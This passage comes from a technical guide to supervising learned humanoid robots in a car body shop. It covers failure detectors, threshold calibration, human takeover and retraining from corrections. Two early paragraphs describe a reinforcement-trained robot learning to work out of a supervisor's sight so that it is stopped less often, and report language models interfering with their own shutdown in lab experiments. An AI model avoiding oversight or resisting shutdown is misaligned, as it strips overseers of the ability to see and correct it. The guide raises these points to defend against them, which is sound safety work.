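A weaker form of the bias can still enter between versions. If engineers discard every recording that ends in a stop and train the next version on the rest, they favour whatever the robot was doing when nobody stopped it. It may have been handling panels well, but it may also have been working at the far end of the cell, where the associate has a poor view.

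The concern is serious for networks that engineers retrain by reinforcement on data from the plant. If the reward is panels per hour, every stop reduces it, and routes or working positions that lead to fewer stops gain value. Penalizing interventions during training, to pursue Figure's goal of zero per shift, would be worse, because the penalty would be part of the reward and even Q-learning would learn to avoid interventions. A robot run by such a network could end up standing where a person can't easily see what its hands are doing, even if the network has no concept of an off switch.

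Task planners built on large language models are a separate case, because they can reason about a shutdown that appears in their instructions or camera images. In laboratory experiments, some language models have interfered with their own shutdown in order to finish a task. A planner can do this even if its weights are frozen. To protect against it, the stop circuit, its settings and the reset should be entirely outside the planner's reach, with no software command that can change them.

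For networks that learn on site, engineers can mark every stop as externally imposed, leave the interrupted period out of the reward, and never reward a low number of interventions. Before deploying a retrained version, they can also have the robot repeat the same task with and without a supervisor in view, and compare its route and where it stands.

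## Detecting when the robot needs a person

A person can overrule a learned controller only after noticing a problem. The robot places a panel in two seconds, and a technician monitoring several robots on screens will often be looking at another one. Engineers therefore add a *failure detector*, software that computes a running score from the controller's inputs, outputs or internal state and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The alarm can pause the robot, call a person or both. *ARMADA* (2025) gives the usual reason for using a detector, which is that one person can cover several robots because nobody has to watch all the time.

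Many detectors rely on how current controllers plan. A controller predicts a *chunk* of future movements, carries out the first part, then predicts again. In the tests in *FailureSpot* (2026), the controller π0 predicted 50 steps and carried out five before replanning, so consecutive chunks overlapped and software could compare them.

### What each signal catches and misses

**Disagreement among sampled actions.** Many controllers involve some randomness, so the same camera image can produce different movements. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, sample a batch of action chunks at each step, measure how much it differs from the previous batch where the two overlap, and add up the differences over the run. The total climbs quickly if the hand keeps switching between the left and right edge of a panel, but stays low if the controller steadily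 places the panel on the wrong fixture. In simulated tasks where most failures were of this steady kind, the method caught only 44 per cent of them.

Sampling also takes time. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) needed 1.45 seconds per step to draw 256 predictions on a workstation graphics card. In *ActProbe*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) use only the chunk that the controller produces anyway. They compare each chunk with the previous one and track the size of the commanded movements, since oversized corrections often precede a failure. This takes about 3 milliseconds.

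**Unfamiliar inputs.** Xu and colleagues train a network only on successful runs, then use it to score how unlikely the current camera images and joint positions are. The method suits a plant with hundreds of good cycles and few recorded failures, and it can catch problems nobody listed in advance, such as a panel hanging from one corner of the rack. But the team noticed that the scores sometimes depended less on the images than on simple facts such as whether the gripper was open. The method can therefore miss small errors, and a panel 6 millimetres out of place might well pass if the gripper is in its normal state.

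The opposite error is to treat everything new as a failure. Agia and colleagues tested simulated robots on closing boxes of unfamiliar sizes. Three methods that compared the scene with earlier successful runs raised a false alarm in every run that succeeded.

**Features inside the network.** *SAFE* (2025) describes a small network that reads the last layer of a vision-language-action model and learns from successful and failed runs to predict failure. In one simulator, the internal states of failing runs from different tasks fell in the same region, so a detector trained on one task could detect failures in another. The detector adds less than a millisecond. According to *VLA-FAIL* (2026), internal features can also reveal an unfamiliar situation while the robot's movements still look smooth.

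This kind of detector can miss failures unlike those it was trained on. It also needs access to the controller's internals, which a supplier may refuse, and engineers would probably have to retrain it for every new version of the controller.

A second model can check the robot's progress. Agia and colleagues give a general vision-language model a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and ask whether the robot is failing. This catches steady mistakes that comparing chunks misses, such as stalling or carrying the object to the wrong place. It is weaker on quick, subtle errors. GPT-4o caught 77 per cent of the failures in the box-closing task, and when given a single image instead of a video, it classified every run as a failure. Its answers took 14 seconds on average in 2024, seven times as long as placing a panel. Newer models may be faster,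 but the check still suits slow failures best.

The second model also has to be good at detecting robot failures. *Guardian* (2025) describes one that checks a real arm's plans and movements and returns its reasons so that the robot can replan. A general model used in its place, which had not been trained on robot failures, confused success with failure so often that the arm did worse in normal operation than with no checker.

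A plain process check can use a sensor in the fixture to confirm that the panel touches both locating pins, or a timer to raise an alarm when a cycle takes too long. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, distinguishes monitors that check explicit rules from monitors that define failure heuristically. Explicit rules are easy to audit because anyone can read them, as in "both pins covered within 37 seconds". But monitors that use them usually detect a problem only after it has happened, and a pin sensor will not detect a scratch in the middle of the panel.

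A timer can detect failures surprisingly well. *SAFE* notes that in one popular simulator, successful runs stop when the task is done while failed runs continue to the time limit, so a detector that only counted seconds would separate them perfectly. To prevent this, it compares all runs of a task at the same length. A plant should similarly check whether an expensive learned detector raises alarms earlier than a timer would.

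### Results on real robots

Agia and colleagues combined their chunk comparison with the second model and called the result Sentinel. They set its threshold on 10 successful runs of a mobile robot that had to push a chair, then tested it on another 10 successful runs and 10 failed ones. Comparing chunks caught 8 of the 10 failures with one false alarm, and the second model caught 9 with none. Together they caught all 10 with one false alarm. The alarms came 9.6 seconds into the run on average. The team designed Sentinel to notice failures as they happen, not to predict them, so the 9.6 seconds is not advance warning.

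With so few runs, the true rate of detection could be as low as 74 per cent and that of false alarms as high as 39 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence for each. The result also covers only one task.

*SAFE* reports a broader test with a fixed Franka arm on 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or putting a lid on a pot. The team recorded 30 successes and 30 failures for each task and kept three tasks out of the detector's training. They measured the probability that a random failed run scores higher than a random successful one, where 50 per cent is guessing. On the three new tasks, *SAFE* did better than the other methods, but none exceeded 64 per cent. In simulation, *SAFE* averaged 78 per cent. The team suggests that the real tasks failed in too many different ways to produce a common pattern in the network.

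Warning time matters more to a plant, and *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports it for a real robot. On a task with a stove, the best detector caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in 8 successful attempts. The median alarm came two seconds before the operator stopped the attempt. On a task with cups, the best detector caught 8 of 14 failures, again with one false alarm. It caught all six failures at the second cup but none of the four at the first, because those attempts ended before the robot reached any state the detector had learned.

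Two seconds is too little time for someone in another room to look at the right screen, understand the scene and act. The alarm therefore has to pause the robot or start an exit plan by itself, and the person then decides what happens next.

Huang and colleagues tested their detector on a two-armed Unitree G1-D humanoid that had to pick up a pear or a milk carton and put it in a dish. They ran 12 trials of each task and afterwards replayed the recorded movements through the detector, using a threshold set entirely in simulation. A trial counted as correct if the detector raised an alarm in a failed run or stayed silent in a successful one. The detector was correct in 6 of the 12 pear trials and 5 of the 12 carton trials, while two competing methods were correct in no more than 3 trials of either task. The team presents this as a successful transfer from simulation to a real robot, but 11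 out of 24 is about what random guessing would achieve. The published counts also do not separate missed failures from false alarms.

Fall detectors do much better. In the tests in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026), a monitor predicted every fall and raised no false alarms during undisturbed walking or gentle pushes. It switches the robot to a balancing controller without needing a person. Falls are probably easier to detect because they look the same in every plant and engineers can simulate as many as they like, whereas the appearance of a badly seated panel varies with the fixture, the panel and the tolerance.

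### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

A score is only useful with a threshold above which it counts as too high. *Conformal calibration* sets this threshold from successful runs so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate.

Suppose the plant records the highest score in each of 99 successful cycles and accepts false alarms in 5 per cent of good cycles. With the n scores sorted from lowest to highest, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1) × (1 − 0.05), rounded up, which here is the 95th. If the next good cycle comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and only five of those are above the threshold. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5 per cent, whatever the detector measures and however poor the detector is. With only 10 calibration runs, as in the chair test, no usable threshold can guarantee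 a false-alarm rate below 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent.

Xu and colleagues and the *SAFE* team let the threshold vary over the cycle, because scores normally rise at difficult moments such as a grasp. A fixed threshold high enough for the grasp would be too lax for the walk.

Even when nothing changes, the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 99 cycles, the threshold a particular plant gets will typically produce a false-alarm rate between about 2 and 9 per cent. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so even a detector that produced random numbers would meet it. To bound the share of missed failures as well, engineers need recorded failures for the calibration, as Agia and colleagues point out.

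The guarantee weakens when the factory changes because the next cycle no longer comes from the same conditions as the 99. Xu and colleagues showed this with a two-armed robot that folded a red towel and wiped up a spill, in 50 test runs per task. Across those tests, the best detector in each setting averaged about 74 per cent accuracy, with successes and failures weighted equally. The team then crumpled the red towel, placed an unfamiliar spatula beside it, and replaced the white or grey towel normally used on the spill with a green one. With the old thresholds, most methods got worse, and some flagged nearly every run as a failure, including the successful ones. Thresholds based on successful runs under the new conditions worked better.

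The team adds that many of the successes under new conditions were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm. That is fair in a laboratory, but in a factory a shift lead would still get a call in almost every cycle. Not every change causes so many alarms. In simulation, the old thresholds still worked after the team moved a camera by 10 centimetres.

In a body shop, a new panel supplier, different lighting, worn gripper pads or a retrained controller could each invalidate the threshold. *SAFE* missed its intended false-alarm rate on three of five benchmarks just because the detector faced tasks that the calibration had not included. *SAFECAST* (2026) describes training and calibrating the detector on deliberately altered images and instructions, which should help with the changes that engineers anticipate. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated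 Latent Probing* (2026) reports bounds on both misses and false alarms that held in up to 86 per cent of runs on new tasks, against at most 21 per cent for earlier methods. This is a large improvement, but the bounds still failed in about one run in seven even in the best case, so they are not a guarantee.

The practical remedy is to recalibrate after every such change. A robot that completes 600 cycles in an eight-hour shift needs about 80 minutes to collect 99 successful cycles for calibration. Someone has to inspect the panels from those cycles, because a bad panel in the calibration set can raise the threshold and hide later failures of the same kind.

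### Thirty-five calls, five of them real

Suppose a robot completes 600 cycles in a shift and 1 per cent of them fail. The detector catches 90 per cent of failures and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of good cycles, which would be a strong result compared with the experiments above.

- Six cycles fail, and the detector catches 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 of them.
- 594 cycles go well, and the detector raises an alarm in 0.05 × 594 = 29.7 of them.
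- Staff get about 35 calls, of which about 5 are real.

In an eight-hour shift, that is a call every 14 minutes and a justified one every hour and a half. About 15 per cent of the calls are justified, even though the detector classifies about 95 per cent of cycles correctly. Good cycles are so much more common than failures that even a small error rate among them produces more false calls than justified ones.

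This effect is hard to see in laboratory tests because they usually contain about as many failures as successes. In the chair test, 10 of Sentinel's 11 alarms were real. With the same detection and false-alarm rates in the factory, staff would get 65 calls a shift, of which 6 would be real. The share of real calls falls further as the robot becomes more reliable. If only 0.1 per cent of cycles fail, the detector in the example produces about 30 calls a shift, and about one in 56 is real.

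At a 1 per cent failure rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9 per cent (5.4 / 594) for half of the calls to be real. Conformal calibration needs at least 109 successful cycles to guarantee a rate that low.

### Damaged parts against ignored alarms

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more failures. The table shows four settings of one imaginary detector, with the same 600 cycles and six failures. Each call costs €10 in staff time and lost production. Each missed failure costs €200 if it spoils a panel, or €1,000 if the panel also damages the fixture.

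| Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms | Calls per shift | Missed failures per shift | Cost at €200 a miss | Cost at €1,000 a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 15% | 95 | 0.1 | €974 | €1,070 |
| Medium | 90% | 5% | 35 | 0.6 | €471 | €951 |
| High | 70% | 1% | 10 | 1.8 | €461 | €1,901 |
| Very high | 50% | 0.2% | 4 | 3.0 | €642 | €3,042 |

If staff answer every call, as the table assumes, the medium and high settings cost almost the same with cheap panels, and the medium one is clearly better with an expensive fixture. But if staff get used to false alarms and act on only half of the 35 calls at the medium setting, they catch 2.7 failures, fewer than the 4.2 they would catch by answering all 10 calls at the high one. How many calls people can handle depends on staffing, and this should be settled before anyone picks the threshold.

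The table is also based on the assumption that a real alarm always saves the panel. *RESCUE* (2026) argues that a detector should be judged together with the intervention its alarm triggers, not by its predictions alone. The method returns the robot and its controller to the moment of the alarm and compares how much effort it takes to complete the task with different interventions. A correct alarm can come too late to help, and if it freezes the robot while a panel is half seated on the fixture, it may cause more trouble than it prevents. A plant that intervenes at every alarm also never finds out which runs would have succeeded without help, so its measured false-alarm rate depends partly on guesswork.

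Combining detectors does not avoid the trade-off. If any one of several detectors can call a person, the false alarms add up, so two detectors with false-alarm rates of 5 per cent each can produce nearly 60 false calls a shift. In the simulated tasks with mostly steady failures, Sentinel raised detection from 44 to 93 per cent but produced 7 per cent more false alarms. An integrator can match the robot's response to how strongly each signal indicates a failure. A missing signal from the fixture's pins should stop the cycle, while a slightly unusual camera image might only make the robot slow down until the next check.

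### When a detector may protect people

A detector that misses one failure in ten can be adequate for quality, where each miss wastes a panel, but it is far from adequate for protecting people. If someone steps into the robot's path once an hour and the detector misses one entry in ten, the robot will fail to stop for a person about every ten hours. Performance level d allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. The comparison is rough, but better tuning will not close a gap of that size.

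The detectors described here also lack the independence a safety controller needs, because they typically use the learned controller's cameras and some read its internal layers. If a detector is used only to protect the quality of the work, it is enough for the robot to pause when the detector's scores stop arriving. A safety function such as a protective stop needs its own sensors and a known failure rate. In the EU, a learned detector that triggers such a stop may also need assessment by a notified body, as described earlier for networks that recognise people.

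A quality detector can still make the cell safer if, like any other automatic source, it is only allowed to tighten restrictions. An alarm from it may slow or stop the robot, but the absence of an alarm must not open a gate or mute the light curtain.

The monitor that Sun and colleagues built to recognise when a humanoid could not stop safely comes closer to a safety role. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* says the monitor currently alerts a human operator, who could then stop the robot or move it to a less risky place. The institute says the monitor could support certification, although it still missed some unsafe moments on the real robot. Pressing stop may be the wrong response to its alarm, so staff have to know beforehand what else they can do, such as steering the robot away from the rack first.

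## Taking over control and handing it back

When a failure detector pauses the robot and calls someone, that person rarely has to take full control. If a panel hangs crooked on the rack, a simple approval, a new instruction or a two-centimetre push may be enough. The smallest intervention that solves the problem is usually best, because fuller control takes longer to set up and needs more skill.

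### Five ways to help short of a stop

The table lists the options in rising order of human control. The delays are rough estimates, since no published standard sets them for humanoids.

| Help | Interface | Delay it tolerates | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or refuse a step | Button beside a picture of the planned step | Minutes, because the robot waits | Approving out of habit, or from a picture that hides the problem |
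| Change the goal in words | Typed or spoken instruction to the task planner | Several seconds, if the robot holds still meanwhile | The planner picks a different panel from the one the person meant |
| Nudge or correct a movement | Joystick or 3D mouse while the learned controller keeps running | About a quarter of a second | Correcting too late, or working against the controller |
| Drive the robot remotely | VR headset, motion-capture suit or exoskeleton | About a tenth of a second for quick movements, more if the operator waits after each one | A jerk at the start, or overcorrection |
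| Go to the robot and help by hand | Hands, tools, a hoist | Minutes, if the robot is in a state it can hold | Reaching in while the motors still have power |

People need to see what they are approving. For machines with self-evolving behaviour, the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers, where relevant, to make the machine communicate its planned actions in a way operators understand. A screen that shows panel 14 and an arrow to the left-hand fixture does this better than a button marked "Continue". The robot also needs a set response when the person refuses, which the exit plan for that phase can supply.

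Instructions given in words go to the task planner, which has no safety rating, so saying "stop" into a microphone is no substitute for pressing the stop button.

When a person nudges the robot while its controller is still running, the two sources of commands can conflict. Suppose the controller wants to pass a locating pin 3 cm to the left and the person pushes 3 cm to the right. Software that averages the two commands steers the hand into the pin. In *HG-DAgger*, a study of self-driving cars, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) also warn that people who notice software altering their inputs tend to overcorrect, as pilots sometimes do. They gave the human driver exclusive control until the driver handed it back. Nudges suit small corrections in free space, but anything near the fixture calls for a full takeover.

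### A takeover in six steps

In the car, a driver took control by turning the steering wheel and returned it by pressing a button. Taking over a humanoid is harder, because the operator's arms are almost never in the same position as the robot's. *ROVE* (2026), a study from the Chinese company XPENG, describes a way to handle this on a humanoid with five-fingered hands. Suppose the robot has placed a panel crookedly on the fixture, with one pin in its hole and the other next to its hole.

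1. **Hold.** A supervisor pauses the learned controller's commands. The robot keeps its pose and its grip, and the balance controller keeps running.
2. **Show the state.** The operator sees the scene through the robot's cameras. They also need to know why the robot called, how much weight the hands carry and which joints are near their limits. In *Teleopit* (2026), the operator's head movements turn the robot's camera, so the operator can look around while still controlling the hands.
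3. **Align.** The operator moves their own body and hands into the robot's pose as closely as possible. XPENG's operator does this wearing a VR headset, while the supervisor waits.
4. **Blend.** The supervisor switches to remote driving, and a filter smooths the remaining difference. If the operator's hand is 15 cm away from the matching position, an immediate switch would command a 15 cm jump. Spread over one second, the same difference moves the robot's hand at 0.15 m/s. The robot should blend from its held pose, because blending with the learned controller's live output would bring back the conflict at the pin.
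5. **Act.** The operator lifts the panel slightly, shifts it and seats both pins. All limits on speed, force and workspace stay in force.
6. **Check and hand back.** One named person confirms that the robot can safely resume and returns control by a deliberate act.

The blending step can also use the operator's movement since the switch instead of their absolute position. The robot's hand then starts where it was, and moving the operator's hand 2 cm to the left moves the robot's hand 2 cm to the left. But the operator's and robot's poses stay offset, so the operator may run out of reach before the robot does.

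Even with these precautions, skilled operators in the XPENG study hesitated, pulled the hand back or needed time to get used to the robot's posture when they first took over. The team calls this the adaptation stage. Operators had no sense of touch, and the robot had no wrist cameras, which the team says limits precise work. The procedure also occupies two people, so the staffing plan has to include both. The team removed the pauses from its recordings, which makes sense for training, but a plant that did the same would not know how long its line had stood still.

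Handing back is the part that integrators can most easily neglect, because by then the problem seems solved. They could require all of these conditions:

- The robot stands stably, and the panel is either released or firmly held.
- The task has reached a phase from which the controller has learned to start. A person can easily leave the hands in a pose that never occurred in training.
- The failure detector's score has stayed below a stricter threshold than the alarm threshold for a few seconds. With a single threshold, control could bounce back and forth.
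- The software has deleted any movements that the controller planned before the takeover.
- Nobody is in the danger zone.

The fourth condition matters because learned controllers plan movements in chunks. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that their models often compute only a few times a second. If a chunk planned before the takeover is still stored at hand-back, the robot may start by reaching for where the panel used to be.

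Handing control back can be simpler if the human operator and the learned controller drive the robot through the same interface, as they do in *LocoPilot* (2026). The handover then means switching the source of the commands, and any limits applied to commands after they pass through the interface apply to both.

Under the Machinery Regulation, a significant change in operating conditions is treated like a start, so a person normally has to trigger it with a control meant for that purpose. Machines in automatic mode may resume by themselves if that creates no hazard, but an integrator would find it hard to show this just after a failure. From the control position, the operator must be able to see that the danger zone is empty, or the system must prevent a start while someone is inside. Where neither is possible, the machine must give a warning early enough for people to get out or prevent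 the start. An operator in another room who sees only the robot's head camera feed can't check the space behind the robot and needs a scanner or a locked gate.

### What a delay costs

If it takes 200 ms in total for the camera image to reach the operator and the command to return, a robot hand moving at 0.5 m/s travels 10 cm before a correction arrives. The operator's reaction time adds about 200 ms, which doubles the distance to 20 cm. Noticing an error takes much longer than reacting to an expected signal. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) found that the operator stepped in about two seconds after a robot arm began to go wrong, long enough for a hand moving at 0.5 m/s to travel a metre.

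The delay varies widely between systems. *ExtremControl* (2026) compares humanoid remote-driving systems by measuring, in their published videos, how long the robot's hand lags behind the operator's. The lag was roughly 180 to more than 700 ms for earlier systems, and 54 ms with wired motion capture or 64 ms with a wireless VR headset for *ExtremControl*'s own. These estimates come from a competitor of the earlier systems, and they leave out the time the camera picture needs to reach the operator. *Teleopit* reports 50 to 150 ms for each of several signal paths over Wi-Fi, so the table adds 100 ms for the picture. It shows how the delay affects placing a panel within 5 mm, assuming the operator steers by sight alone and reacts instantly.

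| Delay to the robot | Round trip | Travel at 0.5 m/s | Highest speed that keeps travel under 5 mm | Time for the last 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 ms | 154 ms | 8 cm | 32 mm/s | 3 s |
| 180 ms | 280 ms | 14 cm | 18 mm/s | 6 s |
| 700 ms | 800 ms | 40 cm | 6 mm/s | 16 s |

Even the fastest system takes longer than the two seconds that Figure allowed for placing a panel at Spartanburg, so remote driving can rescue a cycle but can't keep up with the line. Operators of slower systems move, wait and correct. *HuMiT* (2026) reports this for two older systems, although they remained stable. In a harder test, catching a thrown ball, the paper's new system succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and the older ones never did. The team attributes the remaining misses to differences between the operator's reach and the robot's, so a shorter delay solves only part of the problem.

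Part of the delay comes from the motors. A joint controller that receives only a target position has to fall behind before it pushes, because the gap between target and actual position produces the torque. *ExtremControl* also passes on a share η of the target's speed, which reduces the lag to about

2(1 − η) / ω

where ω describes how stiffly the joint follows its target. With an illustrative ω of 20 per second, the lag is 100 ms when η is 0 and 30 ms when η is 0.7. The team reports a saving of about 70 ms on its robot. Passing on the full speed would make the joint overshoot. A stiffer joint would also lag less, but it would hit harder if the hand struck something.

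An integrator can set the speed limit to drop automatically whenever someone drives the robot remotely, and to drop further if the measured delay rises. When the connection is poor, it is often better to let the robot do more of the work itself, because approvals and new instructions still work with a one-second delay that would make steering by hand unworkable.

### Who keeps the robot upright

The robot balances itself, even during a full takeover. In *ExtremControl*, the operator's body supplies targets for the robot's hands, feet, torso and pelvis, and a learned network works out joint movements that approach these targets without a fall. Other systems let the operator move the arms directly and steer the legs with a joystick or pedals. *HuMiT* argues for a single network, because an operator can't closely coordinate pedals with arm movements. For seating a panel, separate leg controls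 have the advantage that the robot doesn't take a step when the operator shifts their weight.

The balance network can depart from the operator's commands. For example, it may take a step the operator never made if the robot starts to tip while its hands are on the panel. The operator's commands can also fall outside what the network has learned. *Beyond Retargeting* (2026) warns that direct mappings from human to robot can behave unreliably once the input leaves the range of their training or calibration. This can happen when an operator skips calibration. *ExtremControl* scales hand positions by arm length, which it measures once while the operator stands in a neutral pose. If an operator with 70 cm arms uses a colleague's calibration for 60 cm arms on a robot with 50 cm arms, stretching out fully puts the target 58 cm from the robot's shoulder, 8 cm beyond its reach. Every operator therefore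 has to calibrate at the start of their shift.

If the balance controller is failing, a takeover will not help, because the operator's commands pass through the same controller. The robot should get down to the floor by whatever method still works. *ROVE* does not yet cover tasks that involve walking and lists the safety of interventions during walking as future work. For now, the cautious rule is to take over only when the robot has both feet on the floor.

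### Freeing a jammed or fallen robot

Sometimes a person has to go to the robot, for example because its hand is wedged between a panel and a fixture or because it is lying in the aisle. Yang and colleagues mention a Unitree H1 humanoid that lost control and damaged equipment during testing in July 2025. A robot on the floor can still thrash, and some models will try to get up, so nobody should approach while the motors have power.

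Several clauses of the Machinery Regulation apply to fallen humanoids, though it was not written with them in mind. The manufacturer must limit the need for people to intervene and make unavoidable interventions easy and safe. If blockages are likely, the instructions must explain how to clear them safely. A machine too heavy to move by hand must have attachments for lifting gear, or a shape that standard gear can grip. Digit 5 is heavy enough that a buyer should ask where to attach lifting straps.

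There must also be a way to cut the machine off from every energy source, with a lock if reconnection could endanger someone. It must then be possible to release any remaining energy without risk. After a humanoid's battery is disconnected, the motor electronics may still hold a charge, a raised arm can drop, and a bent panel can spring back.

A plant could use this procedure for the jammed hand:

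1. Press the emergency stop and wait outside until all movement has ended.
2. Check from outside whether anyone is trapped, where the panel is and what the robot is leaning on.
3. Support whatever could move. Hang a standing robot from a hoist, and wedge a fallen one so that it doesn't roll.
4. Disconnect the battery and lock the switch. Everyone who enters the cell adds a personal lock.
5. Wait for the electronics to discharge, lower raised limbs and relieve the tension in the panel.
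6. Try to start the robot from its normal controls, to prove that it is dead.
7. Free the hand, lift the robot out and inspect it.
8. Count everyone out, remove the locks and reconnect the battery.

Robot hands that stay closed without power also keep hold of a trapped finger. Staff need a manual release that works with the battery off, and they should practise using it. If someone is trapped, freeing them comes before the steps that protect the robot.

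After a stop for any cause, the regulation allows a restart only when someone deliberately operates a control provided for that purpose, with an exception for automatic mode. Reconnecting the battery must not set the robot moving. The person who restarts it should stand outside the cell and keep its first movement slow, since the fall may have bent a joint or shifted a camera. The robot should not resume the interrupted task, because the panel and the robot's hands are no longer where its software last recorded them.

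The regulation allows some circuits to stay connected during isolation, for example to protect information, if the manufacturer takes special steps to protect staff. The computer that stores the log could then keep running while the motors have no power.

### Turning corrections into training data

Each takeover also produces a recording of the robot getting into trouble and a person getting it out. A controller trained only on demonstrations lacks such recordings. If the robot's hand drifts a centimetre off course, it is in a situation the demonstrations don't cover, so its next movement is likely to be worse, and the errors build up.

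*HG-DAgger* describes an early method of learning from human takeovers. Kelly and colleagues trained a driving network on 10,000 examples from a human driver, then let it drive and had the person take over when the car got into danger. They added only the data from these recoveries to the training set, about 2,000 examples in each of five rounds. In simulation, the network left the road and hit obstacles less often than networks trained by two older methods. Kelly and colleagues note that the method is unsuitable where people can't quickly recognise and react to danger. A technician following several robots on screens may well be unable to do this.

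Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues went further with a system called Sirius, which retrains a robot arm's controller while the arm is at work. Their idea was that the moment of an intervention also carries information. The robot's movements just before it were probably bad, so Sirius gives them no weight, while the person's corrections make up half of the training mix. Suppose a log holds 10,000 steps:

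| Type of step | Share of the log | Share in training | Weight of each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human corrections | 5% | 50% | 10 |
| Robot steps just before a correction | 3% | 0% | 0 |
| Original demonstrations | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Other robot steps | 82% | 40% | 0.49 |

"Just before" means the last 15 steps, which covers the operator's two-second reaction time. After three rounds, Sirius succeeded more often than the competing methods in all four tasks, two in simulation and two on a real arm. The share of steps that needed a person fell from round to round. Only one operator took part in each task, so the results may reflect that person's skill and caution.

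*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, combined human corrections with the robot's own attempts. A separate network learns to predict how many steps remain until the task succeeds. An action is labelled good if it brings success closer than the network predicted, and bad otherwise, but human corrections are always labelled good. The controller learns from both good and bad actions, with the label as an extra input, and in use it always receives the label "good".

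One of the tasks Amin and colleagues taught their robot, a pair of fixed arms, was folding cardboard boxes for a factory. Each of two rounds used 600 attempts without help and 360 with corrections. The number of finished boxes per hour fell after the first round, but after the second it was twice the starting value, and the robot folded and labelled boxes correctly in about 90 per cent of attempts. Amin and colleagues call intervening "a disruptive event" and say that even experts can't correct consistently or teach finer points such as speed. They use corrections to remove large mistakes and let the robot improve the rest through its own attempts.

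Assuming that corrections are good is riskier with humanoids. XPENG's team tested *HG-DAgger* on its robot, counting every human movement after the takeover as a good example. The retrained controller did worse than the original on both tasks and often hesitated, presumably because it had copied the operators' hesitation. *ROVE* instead treats the adaptation stage as part of the failure and learns only selectively from what follows. Over three rounds, the robot's success rose from 9 to 16 of 20 attempts at wiping a whiteboard and from 17 to 26 of 30 at putting bread into a toaster. The samples are small, but a side experiment supports the explanation. When the team marked the failure as ending at the start of the takeover, success at the whiteboard fell from 65 to 50 per cent.

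Corrections also differ in quality within a single movement. *BEE* (2026) estimates how consistently people correct each direction of movement. If operators always lower the panel by about 2 cm but shift it sideways by varying amounts, the controller stays close to the corrected height and has more freedom sideways. *OopsieRecover* (2026) avoids retraining. A person corrects the robot and describes the intended behaviour in words, and a vision-language model proposes explanations. Software tests these explanations and uses the result to steer the robot in similar situations.

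### Fewer interventions, for better or worse

In the tests of *ARMADA*, the share of the work that needed a human fell by 23.3 percentage points after two rounds of retraining, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius. But *ARMADA* needed more human help than Sirius at the start, so it had more room to improve.

After retraining, the controller in the cell is no longer the one that somebody approved. A retrained version can be worse at first, as the box-folding robot was, so each new version needs approval before it goes back to work. The Machinery Regulation also forbids changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard, including changes made during a learning phase. Retraining must therefore leave speed limits, the workspace and the stop unchanged.

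Comparing model files does not always reveal a change in how a robot behaves. *VLRLA* (2026) describes controllers that improve during use while their parameters stay fixed, because they take their own recent actions and rewards as input. A plant that uses such a controller has to treat the stored history as part of the version, or clear it at fixed times.

The number of interventions is also a poor measure of progress. Suppose 60 cycles a week go wrong and supervisors catch 80 per cent of them, so they intervene 48 times. A month later, they intervene only 24 times a week. The robot may have improved, so that 30 cycles go wrong and supervisors still catch 80 per cent. Alternatively, 60 cycles may still go wrong, but supervisors have come to trust the robot and catch only 40 per cent. Supervisors miss 6 failures a week in the first case and 36 in the second.

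A supervisor's inattention can then make the next version of the robot's policy worse. Sirius treats robot steps without an intervention as acceptable examples, so a missed failure may enter the training data as normal work. If a distracted supervisor takes five seconds to correct a mistake instead of two, the system discards only the last two seconds before the correction and keeps the first three in the training data.

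Retraining a robot's failure predictors makes comparisons even harder. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024) describes a system that updates both the controller and its failure predictors after each round. If the predictors become less sensitive, the robot requests help less often even if its performance hasn't improved.

A plant can tell the cases apart by counting missed failures independently, for instance with the fixture's pin sensors and an inspection of welded parts. In the example, supervisors who intervened 24 times caught 80 per cent of failures if they missed 6, and 40 per cent if they missed 36. The plant should report interventions and missed failures together, and keep cycles with missed failures out of the training data.

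## Dividing supervision among people

Supervisors who miss 36 failures a week may have too much to do, or they may be in the wrong place to see them. The associate beside the cell can hear a panel scrape at the fixture but doesn't know which software version the robot is running. The technician in another room has camera pictures and detector scores from several robots but can't see behind them. The shift lead knows which panels the line needs next, the plant's safety officer knows why the fence is where it is, and the supplier's engineers know how they trained the controller. Automatic monitors don't get tired, but they detect only what they were built to detect. The plant has to divide the work among these people and the monitors, and write the division down.

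### Who may do what

No published standard assigns rights over a humanoid to particular people. An integrator could start from the table below. "Stop" means an emergency or protective stop, and "pause" means the robot holds its position with the motors on.

| | Stop | Pause | Resume | Take over | Change the task | Change the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associate beside the cell | Yes | Yes | Only after her own pause | No | No | No |
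| Shift lead | Yes | Yes | Yes, after any stop, once the cell is empty | Only if trained | Yes, among approved tasks | No, but decides when the robot is free for it |
| Remote technician | Yes | Yes | Only after their own pause or takeover, once the cell is empty | Yes, one robot at a time | Only within the current job, such as picking another panel | No |
| Safety officer | Yes | Yes | No | No | May forbid a task | Approves each change before use |
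| Supplier's staff | Yes | Yes | No | Only in a session that the shift lead opens | No | Install approved versions only |
| Automatic monitors | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |

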